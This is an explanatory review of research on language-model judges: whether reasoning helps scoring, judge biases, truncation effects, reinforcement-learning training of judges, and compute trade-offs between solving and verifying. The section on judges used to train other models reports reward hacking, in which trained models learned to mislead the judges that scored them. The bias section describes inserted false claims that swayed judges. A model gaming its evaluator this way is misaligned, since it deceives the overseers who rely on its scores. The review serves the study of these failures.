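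*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether written reasoning helps when software averages the scores this way. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rated answers from 1 to 9, either one at a time or in pairs, on the four categories of RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. When the scores were averaged, judging without written reasoning was more accurate in 30 of the 40 combinations of judge, format and test.

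An explanation can remove useful information. Suppose a judge rates two answers separately, and one is slightly better than the other.

| Answer and setting | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer, no explanation | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7.3 |
| Worse answer, no explanation | 40% | 50% | 10% | 6.7 |
| Better answer, after an explanation | 1% | 98% | 1% | 7.0 |
| Worse answer, after an explanation | 1% | 98% | 1% | 7.0 |

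When the judge scores two answers without first writing an explanation, 7 is the most likely score for both, but the better one has a higher average score. If the judge first writes that an answer is "good, with minor omissions", a 7 becomes almost certain. When it writes much the same about both answers, their averages are equal and the judge can't tell them apart.

The explanation could also settle on a different score. Suppose each explanation leads to a single score, with the probabilities in the first two rows. The better answer would then win 56% of the time, tie 33% and lose 11%. With half a point for a tie, as in this study, the judge would score 72.5% on this pair, whereas a judge using the averages without an explanation would always pick the better answer. Averaging ratings from many separate explanations would restore some of the lost information, which may help explain why repeated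 ratings improved the judges in Lail and Markham's tests.

The measured probabilities did become more concentrated. When GPT-4o rated single answers on RewardBench, its score typically had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. Removing the explanation raised the four judges' accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when software averaged the scores, but by only 1.4 when it took the most likely score. With averaging, GPT-4o gained only 0.6 percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the smaller models.

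Explanations usually helped when the judge picked the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Without an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers is harder for small models, so working through the comparison helps more than the lost information hurts.

This study appeared in March 2025, before most of the judges that were trained to reason. Its models had no thinking mode and wrote only brief explanations, and the researchers tried only one prompt for each setting. The study therefore shows that a short explanation can make a judge less accurate, but it doesn't show how thousands of thinking tokens would affect accuracy.

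### Later tests in search engines

Researchers have since tested the idea on rerankers, which are judges that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. Search engines sort passages by these scores, so small differences between them matter. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on about 386,000 examples, with or without reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They measured performance with NDCG@10, which is highest when the top ten results are the most relevant passages, in order of relevance.

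The 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason scored 57.4 on ordinary web searches and 27.8 on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning. When the researchers switched its reasoning off, it improved to 58.8 and 30.8. A model trained without reasoning did better still, at 62.4 and 31.0. But the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse on BRIGHT without its reasoning, falling from 15.6 to 11.6.

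The pattern of scores supports the explanation based on judging. On one set of web searches, the 7-billion-parameter model with reasoning on gave almost every passage a probability of relevance below 10% or above 90%. With reasoning off, 21.4% of its scores fell between those limits. Reasoning made the model better at deciding whether a passage was relevant, yes or no, but it lost the finer distinctions needed to rank passages.

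In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without extra training, Qwen3-32B scored 67.7 on one set of web searches when it gave its verdict directly and 58.5 when it reasoned first. Direct scoring wasn't always better in models without extra training, but it was better in nearly every comparison after training. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for correct yes-or-no verdicts, its verdicts became as accurate as a direct scorer's in eight of nine tests, but its rankings were still 0.3 to 3.7 points worse.

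In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give its verdict, write its reasoning and then repeat the verdict. Ranking passages by the probability of the first verdict scored 72.7, compared with 68.2 for the repeated verdict. They conclude that the reasoning weakened the signal. But the model could have copied its first verdict, which would make the second nearly certain regardless of the reasoning. A better test would include the same reasoning without an earlier verdict to copy.

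Reranking results show that reasoning can still reduce precision, even in models trained to reason. This matters most when a system relies on small differences between scores, as when sorting a hundred passages, and much less when the judge only has to pick the correct one of two answers, as on JudgeBench.

*SLMJURY* also tests graded scores, with mixed results. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to think before answering, agreed with two large models' ratings of conversations much better than Phi-4 did (a Spearman correlation of 0.57 against 0.22). Phi-4 agreed slightly better with people's ratings of summaries (0.52 against 0.48). These judges each reported a single score, and the two models differ in training as well as thinking, so the differences in agreement may not come from thinking alone.

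### Are reasoning judges more biased?

Longer reasoning could also give a judge more opportunities to justify a bias. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3, and a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama 3.3 with the original, non-reasoning Llama 3.3.

In one test, the researchers added a false claim that most people favoured the wrong answer. Both reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the researchers describe reasoning models as more vulnerable to such claims. Averaged over four sets of preference data, R1 lost 20.5 points and its non-reasoning counterpart, V3, lost 32.5. The Llama-based reasoning model lost 27.8 points and ordinary Llama lost 36.5. GPT-4o, which doesn't think before answering, lost only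 7.3 points, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned.

Appeals to authority gave a less consistent result. When a false expert endorsement supported a wrong answer to a factual question, the Llama-based reasoning model lost about 20 points of accuracy and ordinary Llama lost 14. But R1, also a reasoning model, lost 11 points, while V3, its ordinary counterpart, lost 22.

Wang, Lou and colleagues also describe a bias in reasoning models, which they present as new and call superficial reflection bias. R1 tended to prefer the second of two answers, and its accuracy was 11 points higher on average when the correct answer came second. They suggest that reasoning models learn from text in which the conclusion follows the reasoning, and so treat a later answer as better considered. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, the preference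 for the later one grew. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark that measures how susceptible judges are to fake reasoning more generally.

V3 also preferred the second answer, and more strongly, with a gap of about 35 points. The bias therefore isn't specific to models that think at length. The researchers suspect that training data shared by the two DeepSeek models contributes to it.

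Comparing R1 with V3 also can't separate the effects of thinking from those of training. Jayarao and colleagues' on-off tests isolate the effect of thinking, which made Qwen3-4B's verdicts more consistent on average under every kind of disturbance. Laddha and colleagues found more mixed results when they gave five judges six roles, such as a strict reviewer or a lenient teacher, and measured the gap between each judge's best and worst accuracy across roles. With the larger budget, the gap grew from 1.1 to 11.7 points for Phi-4-mini, largely because the strict role led it to reject correct answers. The gap also grew slightly for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, but it shrank from 10.5 to 6.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.4 to 0.3 for Qwen3-4B.

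Thinking seems to reduce bias more often than it increases it. The exceptions depend on the judge and the misleading text, so a developer would have to test the particular combination.

### When the judge runs out of tokens

Truncation can also make thinking look harmful. An example with solvers comes from the audit of CoT-Pass@k. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026 in English, switching thinking on lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 91.7% to 40.0%. It raised the share of attempts that hit the 16,384-token limit from 27.9% to 86.7%. On a Turkish translation of the same problems, only 39.9% of attempts with thinking hit the limit, and the share of problems solved fell only from 88.3% to 85.0%.

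A judge can also run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. CoT-Pass@k counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the solver's k attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that a judge approves. The ordinary measure, Pass@k, ignores the reasoning, so the difference between the two should reflect how often the judge rejected the reasoning. In the audit, the judge assessed each correct solution three times, and the majority verdict decided the result. If all three assessments reached the token limit without a verdict, the solution was not approved, even though the judge had never rejected it.

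Gemma-4-26B-A4B reached its limit on 33% to 54% of its judgments of solutions by Qwen3.5 models, depending on the benchmark. Qwen3.6 reached its limit on at most 18%, and by then it had usually written a verdict. For solvers with thinking on, the difference between the two measures at 64 attempts averaged 5.7 points with Gemma as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6, so Gemma looked much stricter.

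But counting each of Gemma's judgments that the token limit cut off as an approval removed 92.7% of the 5.7-point difference, leaving about 0.4 points. The token limit therefore accounts for at most 5.3 points. This is an upper limit because some of the unfinished judgments would have ended in rejection. For solvers with thinking off, the same calculation removed only 47.9% of a 5.9-point difference, so the token limit can't explain most of it.

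The audit also compares two Qwen3.5 solvers at a lower and a higher token limit. On the English AIME problems, raising the limit to about 64,000 tokens cut the share of unfinished attempts from 84–90% to 9–18%. The average success rate per attempt rose from 10.5% to 75.4% for one solver and from 16.2% to 84.5% for the other. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 40.0% to 96.7%, which confirms that the limit had caused the low score.

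Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 were identical for both solvers at every budget on all four benchmarks in the ladder. The judge's accuracy could still have changed, because a problem counted if the judge, Qwen3.6, approved just one solution, even though it rejected some others. The judge's thinking budget also rose with the solver's, so the ladder can't isolate the effect of a larger judge budget.

The same kind of bound shows that truncation can explain only a little of Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5-point loss on GSM-Plus. With 8,192 tokens, the judge failed to give a readable verdict on 0.2% of all items, or about 130 judgments. If all of these had been on GSM-Plus and would otherwise have been correct, its accuracy there would have been 0.6 points higher. The other 9.9 points were lost on readable verdicts.

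## Do judges trained to reason gain more from longer thinking?

Most reasoning models learn to think by solving problems with checkable answers, such as math and coding tasks. Most of the judges described so far applied that skill to judging without being trained to judge. Since 2025, several groups have trained models specifically for judging, and their judges became more accurate. This alone doesn't show that the judges gain more from a larger thinking budget, because training could raise accuracy equally at every budget.

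### Training a judge on its own verdicts

The usual way to train a judge to reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to turn two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, into judges.

Reinforcement learning requires verdicts that software can check, so the researchers first built 22,000 pairs of answers with a known winner. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing answer reached the wrong result. For 17,000 questions from real chatbot users, a language model altered each question and answered the altered version, which served as the losing answer to the original.

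The judge then reads a question with two answers, writes out its thinking and names the better answer. It makes five attempts at each prompt and earns a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that prompt. If three of the five verdicts are right, the average is 0.6, so the right attempts are 0.4 above it and the wrong ones 0.6 below. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all five verdicts are right or all are wrong, no attempt differs from the average, and the judge learns nothing from that prompt. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning for the judge to copy.

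To reduce position bias, the researchers trained on every pair in both orders. They also tried a stricter version that rewarded the 8-billion-parameter judge only if it was right in both orders. The table shows its results on JudgeBench. The single-order figures are averages of the two published accuracies.

| 8-billion-parameter judge | Right in a single order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
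| Before training | 54.9% | 32.3% |
| Trained on one random order | 53.9% | 36.6% |
| Trained on both orders | 57.3% | 42.0% |
| Trained on both orders, with the stricter reward | 58.5% | 45.4% |

Training on both orders added 9.7 points to the stricter measure but only 2.4 to single-order accuracy, so on these hard pairs the small judge mainly became more consistent. On RewardBench, where it saw each pair once, it became much better at picking the right answer, with accuracy rising from 69.5% to 85.7%.

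Whitehouse and colleagues also compared J1 with Llama models that had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The results for the 70-billion-parameter models help separate the effect of learning to think from that of learning to judge. PPE Correctness is a large set of right and wrong answers to exam, mathematics, coding and instruction-following questions.

| 70-billion-parameter model | PPE Correctness, one order | RewardBench, one order | JudgeBench, both orders |
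|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 65.7% | 85.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.3, trained on R1's reasoning | 71.1% | 86.9% | 46.0% |
| J1 | 72.9% | 93.3% | 60.0% |

Imitating R1 gave the model three quarters of J1's gain on PPE Correctness, but less than a fifth of J1's gain on RewardBench. On RewardBench, J1 improved most on safety (14.3 points) and hard chat (12.7), and less on mathematics and code (5.3). Safety and hard chat depend more on what graders count as a better answer, which a judge can learn by practising on labelled pairs.

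During training, most versions of J1 that compared two answers settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning, and the version that scored one answer at a time settled at 300 to 400. The limit was 4,096 tokens, and the reward didn't penalise length. When the researchers added a bonus for more varied output, the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote longer but more repetitive text, and its JudgeBench score fell from 42.0% to 39.4%. They didn't test the finished judges at several thinking budgets, so the results show how well J1 judges with a few hundred tokens, but not how much it would gain from thousands.

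### The same training data, with and without reasoning

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) isolates the benefit of reasoning more directly. The researchers started with Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and trained them on about 420,000 pairs with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They also trained a second set of judges, DirectJudge, from the same starting models and on the same data, to give a verdict immediately. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. The figures for the starting model come from *S2J*, which may have used a different prompt.

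| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B starting model, with reasoning | 88.0% | 56.3% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 75.1% |
| 7B DirectJudge | 86.0% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| 7B Reward Reasoning Model | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.2% |
| 32B DirectJudge | 96.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 32B Reward Reasoning Model | 94.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 91.2% |

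Reasoning added an average of only 2.0 points for the 7B judge and 0.8 for the 32B judge. On mathematics and code, it added 10.5 points for the 7B judge and 7.4 for the 32B judge, cutting the 32B judge's errors there by four fifths. But it lowered the 7B judge's accuracy on safety and the 32B judge's on hard chat. Training the 7B models to judge greatly improved their accuracy on hard chat and safety, even without reasoning. The same division appears in J1, and it fits the earlier finding that switching thinking on helps untrained judges most with mathematics and code.

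Huang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Think-J* that how a judge learns to reason also matters. They trained two small models on two sets of human preferences. One method taught the models to copy only correct verdicts, and another to copy the reasoning as well. Their Think-J method also used the models' wrong verdicts, through reinforcement learning or a related technique.

| Starting model and training data | Verdicts only | Verdicts with reasoning | Think-J |
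|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 54.6% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 77.0% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 83.5% | 79.8% | 85.3% |

Copying the reasoning raised accuracy in two cases, made no difference in one and lowered it in the fourth. Think-J was better in all four, but this doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges that copied verdicts never learned from mistakes. The table also reports the better of Think-J's two training methods in each case, which slightly favours Think-J.

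*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether training increases the benefit of thinking. It treats the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b at high effort as correct and measures how often Qwen3-8B agrees with them about which of two answers is better. Reasoning raised agreement from 79.8% to 85.0% before training and from 90.0% to 94.8% after training.

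The gain was therefore about 5 points both before and after training, or 0.10 after correction for chance. Reasoning removed 26% of the untrained judge's disagreements and 48% of the trained judge's, so by that measure thinking looks more valuable after training. But the two trained judges also differed in their training, since the one without reasoning only copied verdicts, while the other copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then had reinforcement learning. When the judges scored one answer at a time, the gap between reasoning and direct verdicts was much smaller after training.

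### Raising the limit for a trained judge

*Reward Reasoning Model* also tests 7B, 14B and 32B judges on RewardBench with different thinking limits. If a judge reaches the limit while still thinking, the software stops it and allows 100 more tokens for the verdict. The researchers chose 100 because every verdict by the 32B judge had fit within that length. This cap also prevents the judge from continuing its reasoning in the visible reply, as the solver could in Oladri and colleagues' experiment.

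Accuracy rose with the limit at all three sizes. The paper shows these results only in a graph, without figures for the size of each step or where the curves flatten. It also doesn't plot the starting models at the same limits, so we can't tell whether training made the curves steeper. Part of the rise may come from cutting the judges off less often, since they had up to 8,192 tokens for each response in training.

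Liu and colleagues avoided interruptions by training three judges to think for different lengths. They had gpt-oss-120b reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained a separate Qwen3-8B judge on each set of reasoning. The judges then scored single answers from 0 to 9. The agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and, on the scale used here, 100 for perfect agreement.

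| Effort level of the copied reasoning | Average thinking tokens | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Each step multiplied the thinking length by nearly five, but the first added 6.1 points and the second about 3.4. If returns had been log-linear, as OpenAI reports for its solvers on most tasks, the two steps would have added about the same amount. The return was therefore shrinking well before 1,000 tokens. The low-effort judge had 125,000 training examples and the others about 165,000, so the first gain might have been smaller with equal data.

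Longer reasoning can also make training less effective. In Think-J, Huang and colleagues first taught their judges to reason from 707 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. Each example contained a long chain of reasoning and a short explanation summarizing it. After full reinforcement learning, a Llama-3-8B judge that started from the short explanations scored 84.1% on RewardBench. One that started from the complete reasoning scored 78.7%, lower than the 80.8% scored by a judge that skipped this first stage. Huang and colleagues argue that most comparisons depend on one key difference between the answers, so a judge doesn't need to work through everything step by step. They tested this on only one small model, which had no thinking mode before training, so a model already used to long reasoning might respond differently.

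*Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges for harder mathematics and penalized long outputs. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict, minus a penalty that begins at an expected length and reaches 1 at the maximum. If the expected length were 8,000 tokens and the maximum 16,000, a correct verdict after 12,000 tokens would receive half the reward. This trains the judge to stop when more thinking is unlikely to change its verdict.

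In Libra Bench, judges decide whether a single answer to a competition problem is correct, and half of the 3,740 answers are. The best judge without thinking, GPT-4.1, scored 69.1%, and the four general-purpose models with thinking scored 73.7% to 78.8%. These are different models, so thinking may not explain the whole gap. Training on judging still helped models that could already think. Libra's mathematics judge, built from Qwen2.5-32B, scored 81.7%, while another model built from Qwen2.5-32B and trained on R1's reasoning scored 73.7%. Both accepted about 90% of right answers, but Libra's judge rejected 75% of wrong ones and the other model 57%.

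### Several verdicts from a trained judge

*Reward Reasoning Model* also tests parallel scaling. In the first two rows of the table, the judge chooses between two answers. In the last two, it picks the best of many answers by comparing them two at a time in a knockout tournament.

| Test | Verdicts per comparison | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1 → 16 | 82.2% → 84.8% | 91.2% → 91.9% |
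| PPE, pairs of answers | 1 → 5 | 70.3% → 72.4% | 80.7% → 81.7% |
| PPE, best of 32 answers | 1 → 5 | 66.8% → 68.2% | 77.4% → 79.7% |
| MATH, best of 8 answers | 1 → 8 | 88.2% → 88.7% | 90.0% → 90.4% |

Voting helped every time, but the gains were modest for the number of tokens used. On MATH, little improvement was possible because only 91.7% of problems had a correct answer among the eight. A tournament among eight answers takes seven comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. When the researchers compared every pair and rated the answers from their wins and losses, accuracy without voting rose by another 0.3 points at both sizes.

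J1 gained similarly little from voting when it compared two answers. With 32 verdicts instead of one, accuracy across all of PPE rose from 59.8% to 61.3% for the smaller judge and from 69.6% to 70.4% for the larger. The version that scored each answer separately gained much more from averaging 32 scores. On PPE Correctness, the accuracy of its 70-billion-parameter model rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. But single scores had tied on 13.7% of pairs, and breaking those ties at random would have been enough to raise accuracy to about 71.9%. Only about 3 of the 9.8 points therefore suggest better judgement, much as in Lail and Markham's results for GPT-5.4.

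### Newer judges think selectively

Two judges try to avoid long reasoning when a quick verdict is enough. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to give an immediate verdict and to reason at length only if their confidence in it is low. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) gives five quick verdicts and writes out its reasoning only if they don't agree closely enough. RACER leaves this choice to a separate network, but these judges base it on their own first verdicts, so a judge that is confidently wrong will skip the reasoning that might have corrected it.

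Scalar reward models, which output a score without writing any reasoning, also compete well with reasoning judges. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* lists a scalar model based on Qwen3-8B at 73.4% on JudgeBench. This isn't directly comparable with J1's 60.0%, because a scalar model gives each answer the same score in either order, so its verdict can't change when the answers are swapped. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged 64.3% across three other benchmarks, below even the weaker scalar models.

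Other work questions whether rewarding correct verdicts teaches good reasoning, since a judge earns the same reward when it reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) criticises earlier training methods for not checking whether the reasoning is valid. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that rewarding verdicts alone doesn't teach a judge to tell reliably whether code is correct, and adds a reward for reasons that match human ones. Rewarding only the reasons led the judge to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. If much of a judge's reasoning doesn't affect its verdict, letting it reason for longer will do little to improve accuracy.

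### When the verdicts train another model

A judge that scores well on a benchmark may still provide poor rewards for training another model. The model being trained can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. A benchmark contains few such answers because its answers weren't written to exploit that particular judge.

Liu and colleagues tested this with judges based on Qwen3. Some learned to output gpt-oss-120b's scores directly, and others learned its reasoning as well. The researchers then used each judge to train three small models for up to 1,200 steps on questions without checkable answers, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new questions.

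Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned nearly the maximum score from that judge, while its score from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge written marking criteria for each question didn't prevent it either, even though this raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3. Agreement on a fixed test was therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would hold up when used to train other models.

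Scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising for models trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these models, they found that it had learned a consistent way of misleading judges instead of answering better. Its answers also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred them to a baseline model's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Warning gpt-oss-120b about such answers in its instructions didn't solve the problem. The high scores therefore show that the reasoning judges reproduced gpt-oss-120b's preferences, including its weaknesses, more faithfully, but not that the models became more useful.

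Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, didn't achieve even this result and failed in the same way as judges without reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, the two kinds of reasoning judge had almost the same agreement on the fixed test (85.1 and 85.9).

Longer reasoning did help the judges that had copied it. Models trained with the low-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking, those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, and those trained with the high-effort judge received the highest average scores from gpt-oss-120b. Going from 200 to 982 thinking tokens seems to have mattered more here than the 3.4-point gain in agreement suggests. But running the reasoning judges took as many processors as training the models they scored.

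Tests with checkable answers give better evidence that a judge's verdicts can improve another model. Zhou and colleagues had Libra's mathematics judge label a 7-billion-parameter solver's answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers, then trained the solver to prefer those labelled right. Its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 57.7% on AIME 2024 and from 39.2% to 43.3% on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 problems, so each gain amounts to about one problem, though the scores average 32 attempts at each. Of the seven judges they tried, those that could think produced better solvers. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, another 7-billion-parameter solver improved steadily on two sets of exam questions with rewards from the 32B judge. Like the models in Liu and colleagues' study, this solver learned from its own new answers throughout training, so a reasoning judge doesn't always lead to reward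 hacking.

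## With one budget to spend, should tokens go to solving or to judging?

A system that both solves problems and checks its own answers has to divide its tokens between the two jobs. This makes their returns directly comparable, because both affect the same score, the accuracy of the final answer. The total cost is

tokens = S × (solving tokens + V × judging tokens)

where S is the number of solutions and V is the number of verdicts on each. Suppose a solution takes 8,000 tokens and a verdict takes 2,000. A budget of 128,000 tokens then buys 16 unchecked solutions, since 16 × 8,000 = 128,000. It could instead buy 8 solutions with 4 verdicts each, since 8 × (8,000 + 4 × 2,000) = 128,000.

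The formula leaves out the compute needed to read each solution, and it assumes that one model does both jobs. If the solver and judge differ in size, you can roughly correct for this by multiplying each token count by the model's number of parameters. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter solver that writes 1,000 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter judge that writes 3,000. By this estimate, the judge uses 30% as much compute as the solver.

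### What a judge has to beat

The simplest way to use 16 unchecked solutions is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. Voting over a judge's verdicts instead combines several opinions of the same answer. Suppose a solver gets a problem right 40% of the time and reaches any particular wrong answer no more than 10% of the time. The right answer will usually win the majority vote, so adding a judge would help little.

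On another problem, the solver might be right 20% of the time and make the same mistake 50% of the time. That mistake will usually win a vote, and adding solutions makes this more likely. But there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 solutions is right, and a perfect judge would find it. With 8 solutions, the chance is 83%. Spending tokens on verdicts leaves fewer for solutions, so even a perfect judge could get fewer problems right.

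In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge could improve on majority voting. They had small open-weight models write four solutions to each problem. A perfect judge would have scored 6 points higher than the majority vote on GSM8K, 12 points higher on MATH-500, and 18 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

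A real judge can also overturn a vote that was right. Agrawal and colleagues calculate how reliable a verdict must be before it should overrule the majority. Suppose answers with three of the four votes are right 75% of the time (odds of 3), and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). The judge's approval of the less popular answer should then overrule the majority only if the judge is more than 3 / 0.25 = 12 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. If it approves 90% of right answers, it must approve fewer than 7.5% of wrong ones. The Llama-based judge that Meta trained falls far short, approving right GSM8K solutions only about 1.7 times as often as wrong ones.

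### Voting wins until it levels off

A judge can look efficient if its own tokens aren't counted. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B solve 128 competition problems from MATH. They trained a copy of the model to write out a check of each solution before giving a verdict, and chose the solution with the best average verdict as the final answer. With 32 verdicts per solution, this method matched majority voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But each verdict was allowed to be twice as long as a solution, so a solution with its verdicts had 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times the token budget of a solution alone. In total, the method's token budget was therefore about 16 times that of majority voting.

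When the researchers varied the number of verdicts and counted all the computation, the judge still needed 8 times as much as voting to do equally well. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so the judge eventually pulled ahead. The researchers found the same pattern with the other models and tests.

| Model, as both solver and judge | Test | Computation to match voting | Best reported gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
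|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA Diamond | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The exact multiples are uncertain, partly because one problem changes the score by 0.8 points on the MATH sample and 3.3 points on AIME. For the Llama and Qwen models, Singhi and colleagues also estimated the relative compute for a verdict from the token limits, so judges that usually stopped early would use less compute than these figures suggest. Voting was still the better use of a small budget for every model they tested.

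The researchers estimated how best to divide a larger budget between solutions and verdicts. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of verdicts per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. A system with ten times the budget should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. Across models, the researchers recommend scaling solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than verdicts, meaning that the power for solutions should be 1.5 to 2 times the power for verdicts.

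### Cheap scores or written verdicts?

Most of a judge's compute goes to writing out its reasoning. A generative verifier does this before giving its verdict, while a discriminative verifier reads a solution and produces only a score, as scalar reward models do. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion. For 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem, the small verifier used 2% as much compute to check the solutions as it took to write them, while Heimdall used about 155% as much to give one verdict per solution.

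The small verifier helped only when combined with voting. The table shows the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model when different methods chose among 32 of its solutions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench mathematics | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
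| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

On all three mathematics tests, picking the solution with the highest score did worse than voting, because a single badly overrated solution can win. A weighted vote adds up the scores of the solutions that give the same answer. The penalty method averages those scores and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as more solutions agree. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times, so a rare answer needs a much higher average score to win.

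Heimdall overtook these combined methods only at larger budgets. At its best setting, two verdicts per solution, it did so on AIME 2025 at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, or 22.5 minutes on one processor. By the study's compute figures, that budget is enough for about 35 solutions with low-compute scores or 9 solutions with two Heimdall verdicts each.

The largest advantage reported for the low-compute verifier, 15.3 points at a budget of 13.8 minutes, is misleading. According to the published timings, Heimdall needs that long to check a single solution twice, so it seems to have had only one solution to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for four solutions, the advantage was 2.8 points.

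*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that written verdicts help more than extra solutions. The researchers used three models without a thinking mode to generate solutions to seven sets of questions in mathematics, science and code. Single solutions were right 38.2% of the time on average. The best discriminative verifier, with 72 billion parameters, raised this to 48.2% when it chose among 8 solutions and 50.6% when it chose among 64. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 51.1% with 8 solutions, and 52.0% when it also checked every step separately. The researchers estimate that choosing among 8 solutions with a reasoning judge took similar or less computation than choosing among 64 with a discriminative verifier.

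The researchers attribute this to errors in scores produced with little compute. The more solutions a verifier scores, the more likely it is to overrate a wrong one enough to select it. With one of the weaker verifiers, accuracy fell from 40.2% with 2 solutions to 35.5% with 64, which is worse than not choosing at all. The researchers add that when there are only one or two solutions, generating more helps more than improving the judging.

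The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The reasoning judges beat verifiers that picked the highest-scoring solution, a method that Montgomery and colleagues found does worse than a plain majority vote on mathematics. The comparison of 8 solutions with 64 didn't include a majority vote, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning judges would have beaten one.

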